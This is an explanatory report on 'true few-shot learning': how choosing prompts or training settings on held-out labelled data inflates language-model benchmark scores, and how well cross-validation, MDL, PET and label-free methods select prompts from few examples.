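# True few-shot learning: how choosing prompts on held-out data inflates language-model evaluations

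## The statistical argument: two ways that choosing a prompt raises a score

Few-shot learning means learning to do a new task from a few labelled examples. A language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, can do this without changing its internal parameters. The user types a few solved examples, adds an unsolved one and lets the model continue. Everything the user types, including any instructions, is called the prompt.

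A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that researchers had been choosing prompts using many more labelled examples than they counted, which made language models look better at few-shot learning than they were. They reserved the term "true few-shot learning" for cases where researchers use only the few examples to make every choice, including the choice of prompt.

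OpenAI's GPT-3 made this style of learning famous. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. They set the task with solved examples such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". With several of these in the prompt, GPT-3 got 86.4% of new passages right. With only one, it got 72.5%, less than the 76.2% it got with no examples and a different layout. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model needs several examples to pick up the pattern.

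Details like these matter because the model continues the text it is given, and incidental features of that text affect the continuation. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that models are biased towards the answer that occurs most often among the solved examples, towards answers near the end of the prompt, and towards words that were common in their training text ("United States" rather than "Saint Lucia", say). So if the last two examples are both labelled "negative", the model is more likely to answer "negative" next, and shuffling the same examples can change the accuracy without adding any information. Small changes in wording can also affect performance, and Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts that differed by a single comma performed differently.

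### How earlier work made its choices

For each GPT-3 test question, Brown and colleagues drew K solved examples at random from the task's training set. More examples usually helped, but not always, so when a task had separate development and test sets, they tried a few values of K on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. A development set, or validation set, consists of labelled examples that researchers hold out for making decisions. On three multiple-choice datasets, they also switched to another formula for scoring the candidate answers because it did better on the development set.

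ADAPET briefly trains a much smaller model on 32 labelled examples per task. In *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) advertised it as using "just 32 labeled examples". But they also used the full development set to choose which saved version of the model to keep and what share of words to mask during training. They did this because the developers of PET, the earlier method whose settings they copied, had "presumably" done the same. Later papers can inherit tuning from earlier ones in this way without anyone counting the labels it used.

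The third case is OpenAI's CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it against short captions, such as "a photo of a dog", that serve as the prompt. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reported that CLIP matched an older supervised network on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's public code that the developers had tuned the captions and class names on those same images, for a reported gain of about 5 points. That figure combines better wording (1.3 points) with averaging over 80 captions (3.5 points). It probably overstates how much the labels helped, since anyone might think of "a photo of a" without them. Still, Radford and colleagues acknowledged that they had repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while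 developing the model.

These three cases are well documented. Perez and colleagues also doubted papers whose authors said they had set everything by educated guess, because they thought such elaborate methods could hardly have been developed without validation data. This inference is reasonable, but Perez and colleagues had no record to confirm it.

### Three settings, and what to compare with what

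Part of the trouble was that "few-shot learning" had come to cover situations with very different amounts of data. To separate them, Perez and colleagues start from the quantity that everyone would like to minimise, the expected loss. In words, this is the average error of a whole procedure on examples it has not seen, taken over the training sets it might have received. In symbols:

EL(A, R) = E[ L( A(D_train, R); D_val ) ]

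Here A is the procedure, including the model, its prompt and its hyperparameters (settings fixed in advance, such as the number of training steps). D_train is the set of training examples, R stands for random factors such as the order of those examples, and L is the loss on unseen examples D_val. E is the average over draws of both D_train and D_val. Nobody can compute EL exactly, and the three settings differ in the data available for estimating it.

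In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the researcher has data from many other tasks and can see which procedure does well on those. In tuned few-shot learning, the researcher has only one task but a large validation set for it, and picks the procedure that scores best on that set. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the small D_train and must estimate EL from it, for instance by cross-validation, which holds out some of the examples and predicts them from the rest.

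Perez and colleagues argued that the tuned setting is not few-shot learning. Suppose a method trains on 32 examples and uses 1,000 more to pick its settings. It needs 1,032 labeled examples, which could instead be used to train an ordinary supervised model. The method should therefore be compared with a supervised model trained on all |D_train| + |D_val| examples, rather than with a method that had only 32.

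The comparison with the supervised model does seem harsh in one respect. Picking one prompt out of 12 extracts at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, from all the validation labels, while training on them can extract far more. A tuned method might therefore lose to the supervised model and still reveal something interesting about what the language model already knew. But few-shot learning is appealing in practice because labels are expensive, and labelling costs the same however little information a method extracts from the labels.

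### Uncounted labels and lucky winners

When a researcher tries several prompts and keeps the best, the reported score can mislead in two ways, and they are easy to confuse.

Suppose the average prompt for some task scores 50% and one particular prompt really does score 60%. With 1,000 labelled examples, a researcher will probably find that prompt. The 60% score is accurate, but it is wrong to describe the result as "learned from five examples", because the researcher used another 1,000 to choose the prompt. This is the main complaint of Perez and colleagues, and a fresh test set can't expose the problem because the prompt will score 60% there too.

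Now suppose that all the prompts are equally good. One of them still scores highest because the examples happened to suit it, and its score falls on new data. This is selection bias, or the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains it as a tendency to pick prompts that "benefited from favorable sampling variation". Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh test set completely removes this bias.

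ADAPET's own scores show that curing one problem leaves the other in place. Tam and colleagues reported an average of 77.3 on the development set, where they had also chosen the saved model, and 76.0 on a hidden test set. The hidden set removes any luck in that choice, yet the 76.0 still owes something to the development labels. (The drop of 1.3 points is no clean measure of luck either, as GPT-3's average fell by 1.4 between the same two sets.)

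In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between asking which candidate scored best on the sample at hand and asking what accuracy to expect on fresh data if one reran the entire search on a new development sample and deployed the result. They argue that evaluations should answer the second question. A sound answer accounts for luck in the selection, though a reader would still want to know how many labels the search used.

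### How large the luck can be

In their main experiment, Perez and colleagues had an average of 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact, and they estimated accuracy on 120 examples. This report uses those numbers in its own calculation of how much luck can raise the best score. If all 12 prompts have a true accuracy of exactly 50% and their errors are independent, the standard error of one prompt's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or about 4.6 points. The largest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt scores about 57.4% on average. The extra 7.4 points are entirely due to luck. Averaging over the 41 kinds of fact doesn't remove this bias, because it is upward for every kind.

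In practice the bias is usually smaller, because researchers tend to score all the prompts on the same examples. If the 120 examples happen to be hard, they are hard for every prompt. An error shared by all twelve scores doesn't change their ranking, and it averages out to zero over many samples, so the bias comes only from errors specific to each prompt. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the expected bias is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it from 7.4 points to 5.3.

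Real differences between prompts also shrink the selection bias, since a better prompt can win with less luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this. If the true accuracies have a spread of s and the independent measurement errors a spread of e, both roughly normal, the winner's lead over the average splits into a real part and a lucky part in the ratio s² to e². If s is 10 points, an invented figure, and e is still 4.6, the winner leads by 17.9 points on average, of which 14.8 are real and 3.1 are luck. In a case like that, uncounted labels matter far more than selection bias.

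With very few examples and a long search, chance can add more to the score than real improvement does. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. They also ran GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, with 16 validation questions. On a question-classification task, the validation score rose by 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On Banking77, a set of customer queries to a bank, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and the real improvement was about 1.2. All these searches reuse the same few questions many times, so they inflate scores much more than a single choice among 12 prompts does.

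### A ceiling on selection bias

Selection bias also has a general limit. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, proved that choosing among M prompts on the same k examples inflates the expected score by at most

√( log M / 2k )

for any loss between 0 and 1, with log the natural logarithm. For a fixed menu of prompts the standard derivation is short. Let X_j be the amount by which prompt j's measured loss falls below its true loss. Hoeffding's lemma, a classical result on bounded variables, says that the average of exp(λX_j) is at most exp(λ²/8k) for every positive λ. The exponential of the largest X_j can't exceed the sum of all M exponentials. Taking logarithms (and applying Jensen's inequality), the average of the largest X_j is at most (log M)/λ + λ/8k, and the best choice of λ turns this into the bound. The prompts' errors need not be independent of one another, so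 the bound also covers prompts that share their test examples.

With 12 prompts and 120 examples, the ceiling is about 10 points, above the 7.4 in the worked case. With 1,000 examples, it falls to about 3.5 points. The larger set therefore removes most of the possible gain from luck, but it also adds 880 labels that a "few-shot" result would not count.

The number of prompts matters less than the number of examples, because it enters through a logarithm, but it can grow very fast if nobody keeps count. Li and Long's full theorem replaces log M with a measure of how much information about the data the chosen prompt carries, and they show that this measure adds up over rounds of editing. Ten rounds with four options each amount to about a million possible prompts, which raises the ceiling to 24 points at k = 120. They also prove that no general bound can improve on this one by more than a constant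 factor, because in the worst case a search does produce inflation of that order.

Real searches seem to inflate scores much less than the worst case. Li and Long built 64 prompt recipes for Banking77 by combining four instruction templates, four ways of retrieving solved examples and four ways of arranging them. With each of two language models, they repeatedly drew k validation queries, picked the recipe with the lowest error on them and tested it on a separate holdout set. The average inflation for the best of 64, in percentage points, was as follows.

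| Reused queries (k) | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 36.1 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.5 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| 128 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 12.7 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 9.0 |

The inflation shrinks with k roughly as the theory predicts, but it is only between one-eleventh and one-sixth of the ceiling, presumably because the recipes, assembled from the same few parts, made many of the same mistakes, and because some were really better than others. These figures are averages, and some draws were much worse. With 16 queries, one selection in twenty overstated accuracy by about 14 points or more. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because 256 queries were the entire validation pool, so every draw used the same ones.

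Li and Long also ran two smaller prompt searches with a real model on tasks with made-up labels. One task was deliberately easy. No overfitting appeared, and it hardly could have, because every recipe answered every validation and held-out question correctly. On the other task, the labels were nonsense words, and the recipes copied 0, 2, 4 or 8 of the validation examples into the prompt. As the search moved to recipes with more copied examples, validation performance improved while held-out accuracy fell. The search did overfit, but this is an extreme case because the prompts contained some of the validation answers. For a researcher choosing among a few dozen finished prompts, the Banking77 figures are probably the better guide.

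## The 2021 experiments: cross-validation and minimum description length against held-out selection

Someone with five labelled examples, a dozen candidate prompts and no other data must use the same five examples to teach the model the task and to choose a prompt. Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of doing this, cross-validation (CV) and minimum description length (MDL). They compared the selected prompts with a random pick and with the prompt that did best on held-out data.

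### Scoring a prompt with five examples

Both methods score a prompt by the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For an input x with correct label y, this probability is p(y|x), and the loss is its negative natural logarithm, −log p(y|x). The loss is 0 at a probability of 1 and 0.69 at a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Counting correct answers instead would leave many prompts tied, because five examples allow only six possible scores.

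For cross-validation, the user puts four of the examples in the prompt with their labels, adds the fifth without its label, and records the model's loss on the missing label. The user repeats this until every example has had a turn as the missing one, then averages the five losses:

CV = −(1/5) Σ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four examples )

For MDL, the user puts the examples in some order. The model predicts the first label after seeing no solved examples, the second after seeing one, and so on up to the fifth, which it predicts after seeing four. The score is again an average:

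MDL = −(1/5) Σ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i−1 )

The name MDL comes from data compression. Anyone who can predict the labels well can encode them in a short message, and the sum of the five losses measures its length. MDL also takes less compute than CV. A language model reads from left to right, so one pass through the text gives all five predictions, while CV needs a separate pass for each missing label.

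The two methods can disagree. Take an invented case with three examples, in which the model gives the right label these probabilities whatever the order of the examples:

| Solved examples seen | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

MDL averages the loss over all three rows, which gives 0.84 for A and 0.71 for B, so B wins. CV always predicts one example from the other two, so it uses only the last row, where A wins with a loss of 0.22 against 0.51 for B. CV seems the better guide here, because in real use the model will see all the examples before it answers. MDL also counts A's higher average loss in the first two rows, which won't affect users.

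### The LAMA experiment

The main test used LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes statements of fact such as "The birthplace of Dante was _". It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. Perez and colleagues left out facts that a model could guess from the name alone, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. For each relation they collected up to 16 prompts, 12 on average. One was written by hand, and the others were mined from Wikipedia or paraphrased automatically. They tested nine models, from a cut-down GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

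Because the order of the solved examples affects the answer, the 2021 experiments used all 120 orders of the five examples, with a different test question at the end of each. One pass through each text gave three measurements. The loss on the fifth label went into the CV score, the losses on all five labels went into the MDL score, and the answer to the test question counted towards test accuracy. The researchers repeated the procedure with five different sets of training examples.

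CV and MDL chose prompts that were only slightly better than average. These prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt and closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With GPT-3 175B, CV chose the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. A smaller model with its best prompt often outscored a larger model whose prompt was chosen by CV or MDL, so a comparison between two models could rank them in the wrong order if only one had a tuned prompt.

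These differences are small compared with the gain from the examples themselves. In the appendix, Perez and colleagues report that GPT-3 175B got 22% of the LAMA questions right with no solved examples and 54% with five. So GPT-3 was learning from the examples, but choosing prompts on held-out data exaggerated how much it learned.

### Luck in the best prompt's score

The best prompt's score is probably too high. Perez and colleagues chose that prompt by its held-out accuracy and describe no separate data for scoring it, so they apparently used the same 120 test questions for both. This selection bias doesn't affect the scores of the average prompt or the CV and MDL picks, because none of those were chosen using the test questions.

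A rough calculation suggests that the bias could matter. The published figures imply that the best prompt led the average by about 8 or 9 points. Assuming a lead of 8.5 points, 12 prompts, accuracy near 50% and errors that are half shared between prompts, about 3.3 of those points would be luck by Hu and Tang's formula, and the best prompt would lead by only 5.2 points on fresh questions. CV and MDL, with their real gains of roughly 1.7 to 3.4 points, would have closed between a third and two thirds of that gap. The degree of sharing is a guess, though, and the noise is smaller for relations on which a model is nearly always right or wrong.

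Luck can't easily explain the whole gap. Perez and colleagues also tried each model's best prompt on the other models. On the next size up or down, it typically kept between a quarter and a half of its lead. A prompt that had won by chance on one model should be about average on another, unless the particular test questions used happened to raise its score on both. GPT-3 175B did better with the best prompt of the next-largest GPT-3 model (39% of the gap) than with the prompt that CV picked for it (24%).

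The experiment probably also understates the gap because it tested few prompts. The archive that supplied most of them has up to 90 for some relations, but Perez and colleagues used a small subset to imitate light tuning. A researcher who searched all 90 would have found a prompt with a higher held-out score, partly because the prompt was better and partly by luck.

### The risk of a bad pick

For most of the models, the prompt picked by CV beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and the one picked by MDL about 55%. There was also roughly a 27% chance of losing about 13 points. The standard error of a single prompt's score is at most 4.6 points, so sampling error can't explain many losses of that size. With GPT-3 175B, CV's pick beat the average prompt only half the time, and in one case in twenty it was 40 points worse.

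Perez and colleagues inferred that larger models make selection less reliable, a problem that "will only become worse with larger models". They suggested that a larger model can draw more complicated distinctions, so it may take more examples to find out how it will behave on new ones. Nine models released in 2019 and 2020 are limited evidence for this, and the sizes of some were uncertain. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the four GPT-3 models that it sold access to, so Perez and colleagues assumed 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI ran the same four on standard benchmarks and found that their scores matched those of models with about 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion. If that is right, the two smallest GPT-3 models were no larger than some of the GPT-2 models, which Perez and colleagues had taken to be much smaller. The largest model's estimated size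 is unchanged, but much of the trend then depends on that one model.

### Remedies that did not work

To see whether more examples would help, Perez and colleagues repeated the test with 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40. They used only models up to an assumed 6.7 billion parameters because larger ones cost too much to run. Neither the accuracy of the chosen prompt nor how often it was the best one improved consistently. The error bars were wide, and the researchers allowed that MDL might have improved a little for some models, but a method that works should do visibly better with eight times the data.

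More computation also made little difference. Averaging over more orders of the same examples stopped helping after one pass for minimum description length and after one pass per example for cross-validation.

They also tried to avoid risky prompts by penalising those whose CV score varied. The adjusted score is

CV_α = (mean of CV) + α × (standard deviation of CV)

where the mean and standard deviation run over different orders of the examples and different choices of the one left out. A larger α means more caution. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an α of 2 gives a figure that about 98% of individual CV scores fall below. With GPT-3 175B, the chosen prompt beat the average 51% of the time at α = 2, against 50% with no penalty. One likely reason is that reshuffling five examples doesn't show what would happen with a different five. A prompt can score steadily on the examples at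 hand and still do badly on others.

Perez and colleagues concluded that the number of examples was the basic limit, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that 40 examples were hardly better than five. The loss may be another cause. CV and MDL rank prompts by the probability of the right answer, while LAMA accuracy depends only on whether the right answer came first. Suppose one prompt gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and its closest rival 0.25, and another gives the right answer 0.4 and a wrong one 0.45. The second prompt has the lower loss but produces the wrong answer. More examples would not fix this mismatch between loss and accuracy.

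In the appendix, Perez and colleagues considered whether a different loss might predict accuracy better. With both CV and MDL, they tried −log p(x, y), which favours prompts under which the model gives the whole example, including the question, a high probability. They also tried a blend of CV and MDL meant to give more weight to predictions made after more examples. (The formula as printed has the wrong sign and would favour the earliest predictions.) A Bayesian form of CV gave more weight to example orders in which the model had predicted the training labels well. All of these picked prompts about as accurate as a random choice, and none was good at finding the best one.

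### Three classification tasks

To see whether LAMA was a special case, Perez and colleagues also tested three sentence-classification tasks. In RTE and CB, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In WiC, it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". They again used five training examples, but only three or four prompts per task, all based on prompts that people had written for earlier papers. They measured accuracy on each task's full validation set.

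Cross-validation (CV) and minimum description length almost always did worse than selection by test accuracy, and they often picked a below-average prompt. Depending on the model, CV picked a better-than-average prompt 38% to 82% of the time on WiC and 1% to 83% of the time on CB. With GPT-3 175B on CB, there was a 20% chance of losing 15 points.

WiC is weak evidence because these models could hardly do the task, so choosing one prompt over another could make little difference. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, list GPT-3's accuracy with 32 examples as 55.3% on the development set and 49.4% on the test set, where guessing would get about 50%. The CB result is more troubling because its prompts differed substantially and the losses were large.

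### Choosing training settings for ADAPET

Any choice made from a few examples might run into the same difficulty as choosing a prompt. To test this, Perez and colleagues took ADAPET, which trains the ALBERT language model on 32 examples per task, and tried to choose its two tuned settings without validation data. They considered 16 combinations of four stopping points (250, 500, 750 and 1,000 updates) and four shares of words to mask (7.5%, 10%, 10.5% and 15%). For each task, they used the first prompt on ADAPET's list. Tam and colleagues had originally reported results with the best prompt for each task, and their prompt-by-prompt scores suggest that this choice alone added about 1.3 points.

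For CV, Perez and colleagues divided the 32 examples into eight groups of four, trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, and repeated this for each group. MDL started with 16 examples and added two at a time. Once they had chosen a combination, they trained a model with it on all 32 examples. They did this for four different training sets and measured the results on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks:

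| How the settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 77.2 |
| Average of all 16 | 73.9 |
| MDL | 73.4 |
| CV | 73.0 |
| Worst on validation data | 69.4 |

Cross-validation and minimum description length did no better than choosing at random. They scored less than a point lower, but this is weak evidence that they did worse, because there were only four training sets and scores varied by 2 or 3 points between them.

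The top row has the same weakness as the best prompt on LAMA, and here the paper's table makes clear that the best settings were chosen and scored on the same validation data. How much this matters depends on the size of the validation sets, which *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists for each task. The last column below shows how far the best of 16 settings would score above the average if all 16 were equally good and their errors were independent. It leaves out MultiRC, where a score depends on groups of related answers.

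| Task | Validation examples | Actual lead of best over average (points) | Lead from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 57 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| WSC | 104 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| RTE | 278 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| WiC | 638 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| ReCoRD | about 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

All 16 models answer the same questions, and some are the same model at different stages of training, so their errors are not independent and the last column is too high. Even so, luck could explain most or all of the lead on CB, COPA, WSC and WiC. ReCoRD shows the clearest sign of a real difference, perhaps 1.5 to 2 points. ADAPET therefore probably loses less than the 3 or 4 points it seems to lose without validation data.

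### The comparison with PET

Without validation data, ADAPET scored below PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), the earlier methods it was supposed to have outperformed. To Perez and colleagues, this suggested that tuning had created a false appearance of progress. But they took the PET and iPET scores from Schick and Schütze and did not rerun either method under the strict rule.

It isn't clear whether PET would have passed. Schick and Schütze wrote that they used no development set to optimise settings and kept those from their previous paper, although Tam and colleagues presumed otherwise. Unlike ADAPET, PET also had the help of several combined prompts and of unlabelled examples, about 9,000 per task on average. Its scores came from a single set of 32 training examples, while the new ADAPET scores were averages over four sets. Under these conditions, PET's lead of about 1 point is too small to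 mean much, though iPET's lead of more than 3 points is harder to dismiss.

The charge of false progress doesn't depend much on this comparison. ADAPET's published lead over iPET on the development set was only half a point. Choosing two settings on that set could easily have raised its score by more than that, even if much of the apparent benefit was luck.

### How many examples would be enough

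ADAPET can train on any number of examples, so Perez and colleagues used it for a preliminary test of how many examples cross-validation (CV) needs to choose better-than-average settings. On WiC and MultiRC, CV needed more than 2,000 to 3,000. On BoolQ, the settings it chose were still no better than average with more than 9,000.

These numbers are weak evidence about prompts. Training a model twice with the same settings can give noticeably different results. CV picks only the settings, so the user then has to train a new model, which may turn out worse. Perez and colleagues suggested that with plenty of data it might be better to set some aside, train several models and keep the one that does best on the reserved part. Choosing a prompt for a model like GPT-3 involves no retraining, so this source of noise is absent and far fewer examples might suffice.

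## Later experiments: when a few examples are enough to choose well

In November 2021, Schick and Schütze replied directly to Perez and colleagues in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*. They accepted that the usual methods could not reliably find the best prompt from a few examples, but argued that users don't need to find it.

### Using every prompt at once

Their method, PET, treats classification as filling in a blank. For film reviews, a prompt might add "It was ___" after the review, with "great" standing for a positive label and "terrible" for a negative one. The user writes several such prompts, and PET uses each one to train a separate copy of a language model on the labelled examples. Together, the copies label a set of unlabelled texts, and PET trains a final classifier on these newly labelled texts. The final classifier needs no prompt, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

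Schick and Schütze tested this on news topics, Yelp star ratings and Yahoo question topics, with 10 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They wrote 23 prompts for each task. PET beat even the best single prompt, and four prompts did nearly as well as all 23. When they added prompts made of random words to three good ones, accuracy hardly changed, even when more than half the prompts were nonsense.

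The comparison with the best single prompt favours PET, because the single-prompt models had no unlabelled text to learn from. Even with only one prompt, PET scored well above the average single-prompt model, so part of its advantage comes from the extra training stage. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared using all the prompts with using only the best one, with unlabelled text available in both cases. Both used iPET, which repeats PET's labelling and training over several rounds. On RTE, the best prompt alone reached 83.1% and all of them together 71.5%. On WiC, the best prompt led by 63.4% to 59.7%, but runs varied by 4 to 6 points. Combining prompts protects against choosing a very bad one, but it can lower the score a lot when one prompt is much better than the rest.

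Schick and Schütze then entered PET in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and hidden test labels. PET's average F1 score was 69.6, against 62.7 for the far larger GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and here it is averaged over the classes. PET came close to the human score on seven tasks, although on one of those the humans did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer. On hate speech, PET scored 24 points below the humans.

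The researchers had no validation set, so they checked for two signs of failed training: accuracy below 50% on the training examples, and the same answer for every input. They doubled the training steps when a model for terms-of-service clauses gave the same answer every time, but made no change when this happened on a task where 49 of the 50 examples shared a label. These decisions required no additional labels.

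PET also had the help of unlabelled texts, which on RAFT were the test inputs themselves, between 150 and 5,000 per task. The rules allowed this, and it would also be possible when sorting a fixed archive, but not when classifying messages as they arrive. However, Schick and Schütze showed on the first three datasets that text written by GPT-2 could replace real unlabelled text, with a loss of no more than a point in all but one case.

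They also wrote every RAFT prompt as a question and answer, because that format had done best on the first three datasets. Perez and colleagues would class this as multi-distribution few-shot learning. This is sensible, since labels from old tasks can be reused on a new one, but the format did not come from RAFT's 50 examples. PET avoids having to choose a prompt, so its success doesn't show that cross-validation (CV) or minimum description length (MDL) can choose one.

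### Repeated random splits

Zheng and colleagues' selection method shuffles the labelled examples, trains on half, scores on the other half, and averages the scores over several shuffles. With 64 examples and four shuffles, each model trains on 32 examples and predicts the other 32. Four-part CV trains each model on 48 examples and predicts the other 16. Their version of MDL starts with 32 training examples and predicts the next eight at each step.

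They compared the methods on FewGLUE, a version of SuperGLUE with few training examples, using PET with the DeBERTa model. For each task, the candidates were up to 48 combinations of a prompt, a learning rate, a training length and a schedule for checking progress. They judged each method by the test score of its chosen candidate, by how well its development scores ranked all the candidates, and by how much the results changed with the number of splits. A rank correlation of 1 means that the development and test scores put the candidates in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

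| Method | Test score, 64 labels | Rank correlation, 64 labels | Test score, 32 labels | Rank correlation, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated splits | 79.0 | 0.72 | 73.6 | 0.57 |
| CV | 78.7 | 0.44 | 74.6 | 0.31 |
| MDL | 77.0 | 0.37 | 69.8 | 0.24 |

Repeated splits were also the most stable, because adding another split doesn't change how many examples each model trains on.

With 64 labels, repeated splits had a much better correlation than CV but raised the test score by only 0.3 points. One reason is that the correlation depends on the order of all the candidates, while the test score depends only on the one chosen. On BoolQ, CV's correlation was −0.05, yet the candidate it chose scored 82.7, the same as the one chosen by repeated splits. Another reason is that Zheng and colleagues tested the models they had trained during the splits. CV's models were trained on 48 examples and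 the others on only 32, so repeated splits had to choose better candidates to match CV's score. With 32 labels, repeated splits scored a point lower than CV. Retraining both chosen candidates on all the labels would compare the selection methods more fairly. A difference of 0.3 points is also too small to mean much when scores on single tasks varied by several points between runs.

Leave-one-out CV, the form that Perez and colleagues used for prompts, did worse than four-part CV on all three tasks where Zheng and colleagues tried it. Its correlation was −0.51 on RTE and −0.80 on BoolQ. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to scoring on one example at a time, which they say makes the choice almost random. An almost random choice would explain a correlation near zero, but not one of −0.80.

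The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen candidate, so it can't show how much any method gained over the average. But a correlation of 0.72 from 64 labels looks far better than the 2021 result for ADAPET, where CV needed thousands of examples to beat the average on some tasks. Differences in the candidates probably explain much of the gap. Perez and colleagues had fixed ADAPET's prompt and varied only two training settings, while Zheng and colleagues also varied the prompt. On RTE, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts and less than 1 point across learning rates.

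How many examples are enough therefore depends on how far apart the candidates are. Hu and Tang give a rule for prompts: n examples can resolve differences of roughly √(v/n), where v is the variance, per question, of the difference between two prompts' results. In their experiments v ran from about 0.03 to 0.2. At 0.2, the smallest difference that a user could begin to detect would be:

| Labelled examples | Resolvable difference (points) |
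|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 16 | 11 |
| 64 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 |

Five examples can expose a disastrous prompt, but counting right answers on them can't separate two decent ones.

### Re-ranking the earlier methods

Zheng and colleagues also reran earlier methods under common rules, with 32 examples for training and another 32 for choosing settings. With ALBERT as the model, PET's score on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, fell from a published 95.0 to 81.8. P-tuning, which learns part of its prompt as numbers instead of words, fell from 76.5 to 63.3 on RTE. Some scores rose, including PET's on RTE. In the published results, ADAPET had scored higher than P-tuning on COPA and lower on WiC, but both results reversed in the rerun.

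ADAPET averaged 74.4 in this rerun, against 70.7 for PET and about 72 for iPET. This counts against Perez and colleagues' suggestion that ADAPET's progress over PET was only apparent. But about 2.6 points of the 3.7-point gain over PET came from one small task, CB, and the two methods tied at 79.0 with DeBERTa.

### Choosing without labels

Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and a user can learn something about a prompt by watching how the model answers them. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, chose the prompt with the highest mutual information between input X and answer Y:

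I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the model's answers across all inputs are spread over the labels. The second is low when the model is confident about each input. Suppose the task is to label reviews as positive or negative. A prompt that leads the model to answer "positive" every time scores 0, because the answers don't vary. A prompt that leaves the model undecided on every review also scores 0, because the two terms cancel. If the model confidently labels half the reviews positive and half negative, the prompt scores 1 bit, the maximum.

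Across eight datasets, this method closed 90% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one on the largest model tested. CV and MDL had closed 20–40% of the gap on LAMA, but the tasks and prompts were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. The method can use as many unlabelled inputs as the user can collect, but it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so a model that confidently reversed every label would also score 1 bit.

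*Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (2022) instead combines the answers from all the prompts into a provisional label for each input, then picks the prompt whose answers match those labels most often. Like PET, it relies on the combined answer being better than most of the individual ones, and it will pass over a prompt that is right when the others are wrong. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) compares both methods with related ones that use entropy alone, which Lu and colleagues had developed to order solved examples.

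### Automatic search with small validation sets

In much of the later work, software proposes prompts, scores them on labelled validation questions and keeps the best. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, assume that a validation set is available and try to reduce the number of calls to the model. By the 2021 definitions this is tuned few-shot learning, but the experiments still show how far a small validation set can be trusted.

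Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, searched for prompts on a fifth of each task's data and tested them on the rest, using models that are now old. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Google's PaLM 2 scored 66.9% with three solved examples picked at random and 72.9% with three chosen by validation score. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with much smaller validation sets, a similar search raised the score only from 72.1% to 72.8%. Searching for better instructions on MMLU improved validation scores at least as much as searching for better examples, but when the prompt included solved examples, the new instructions did not raise test scores.

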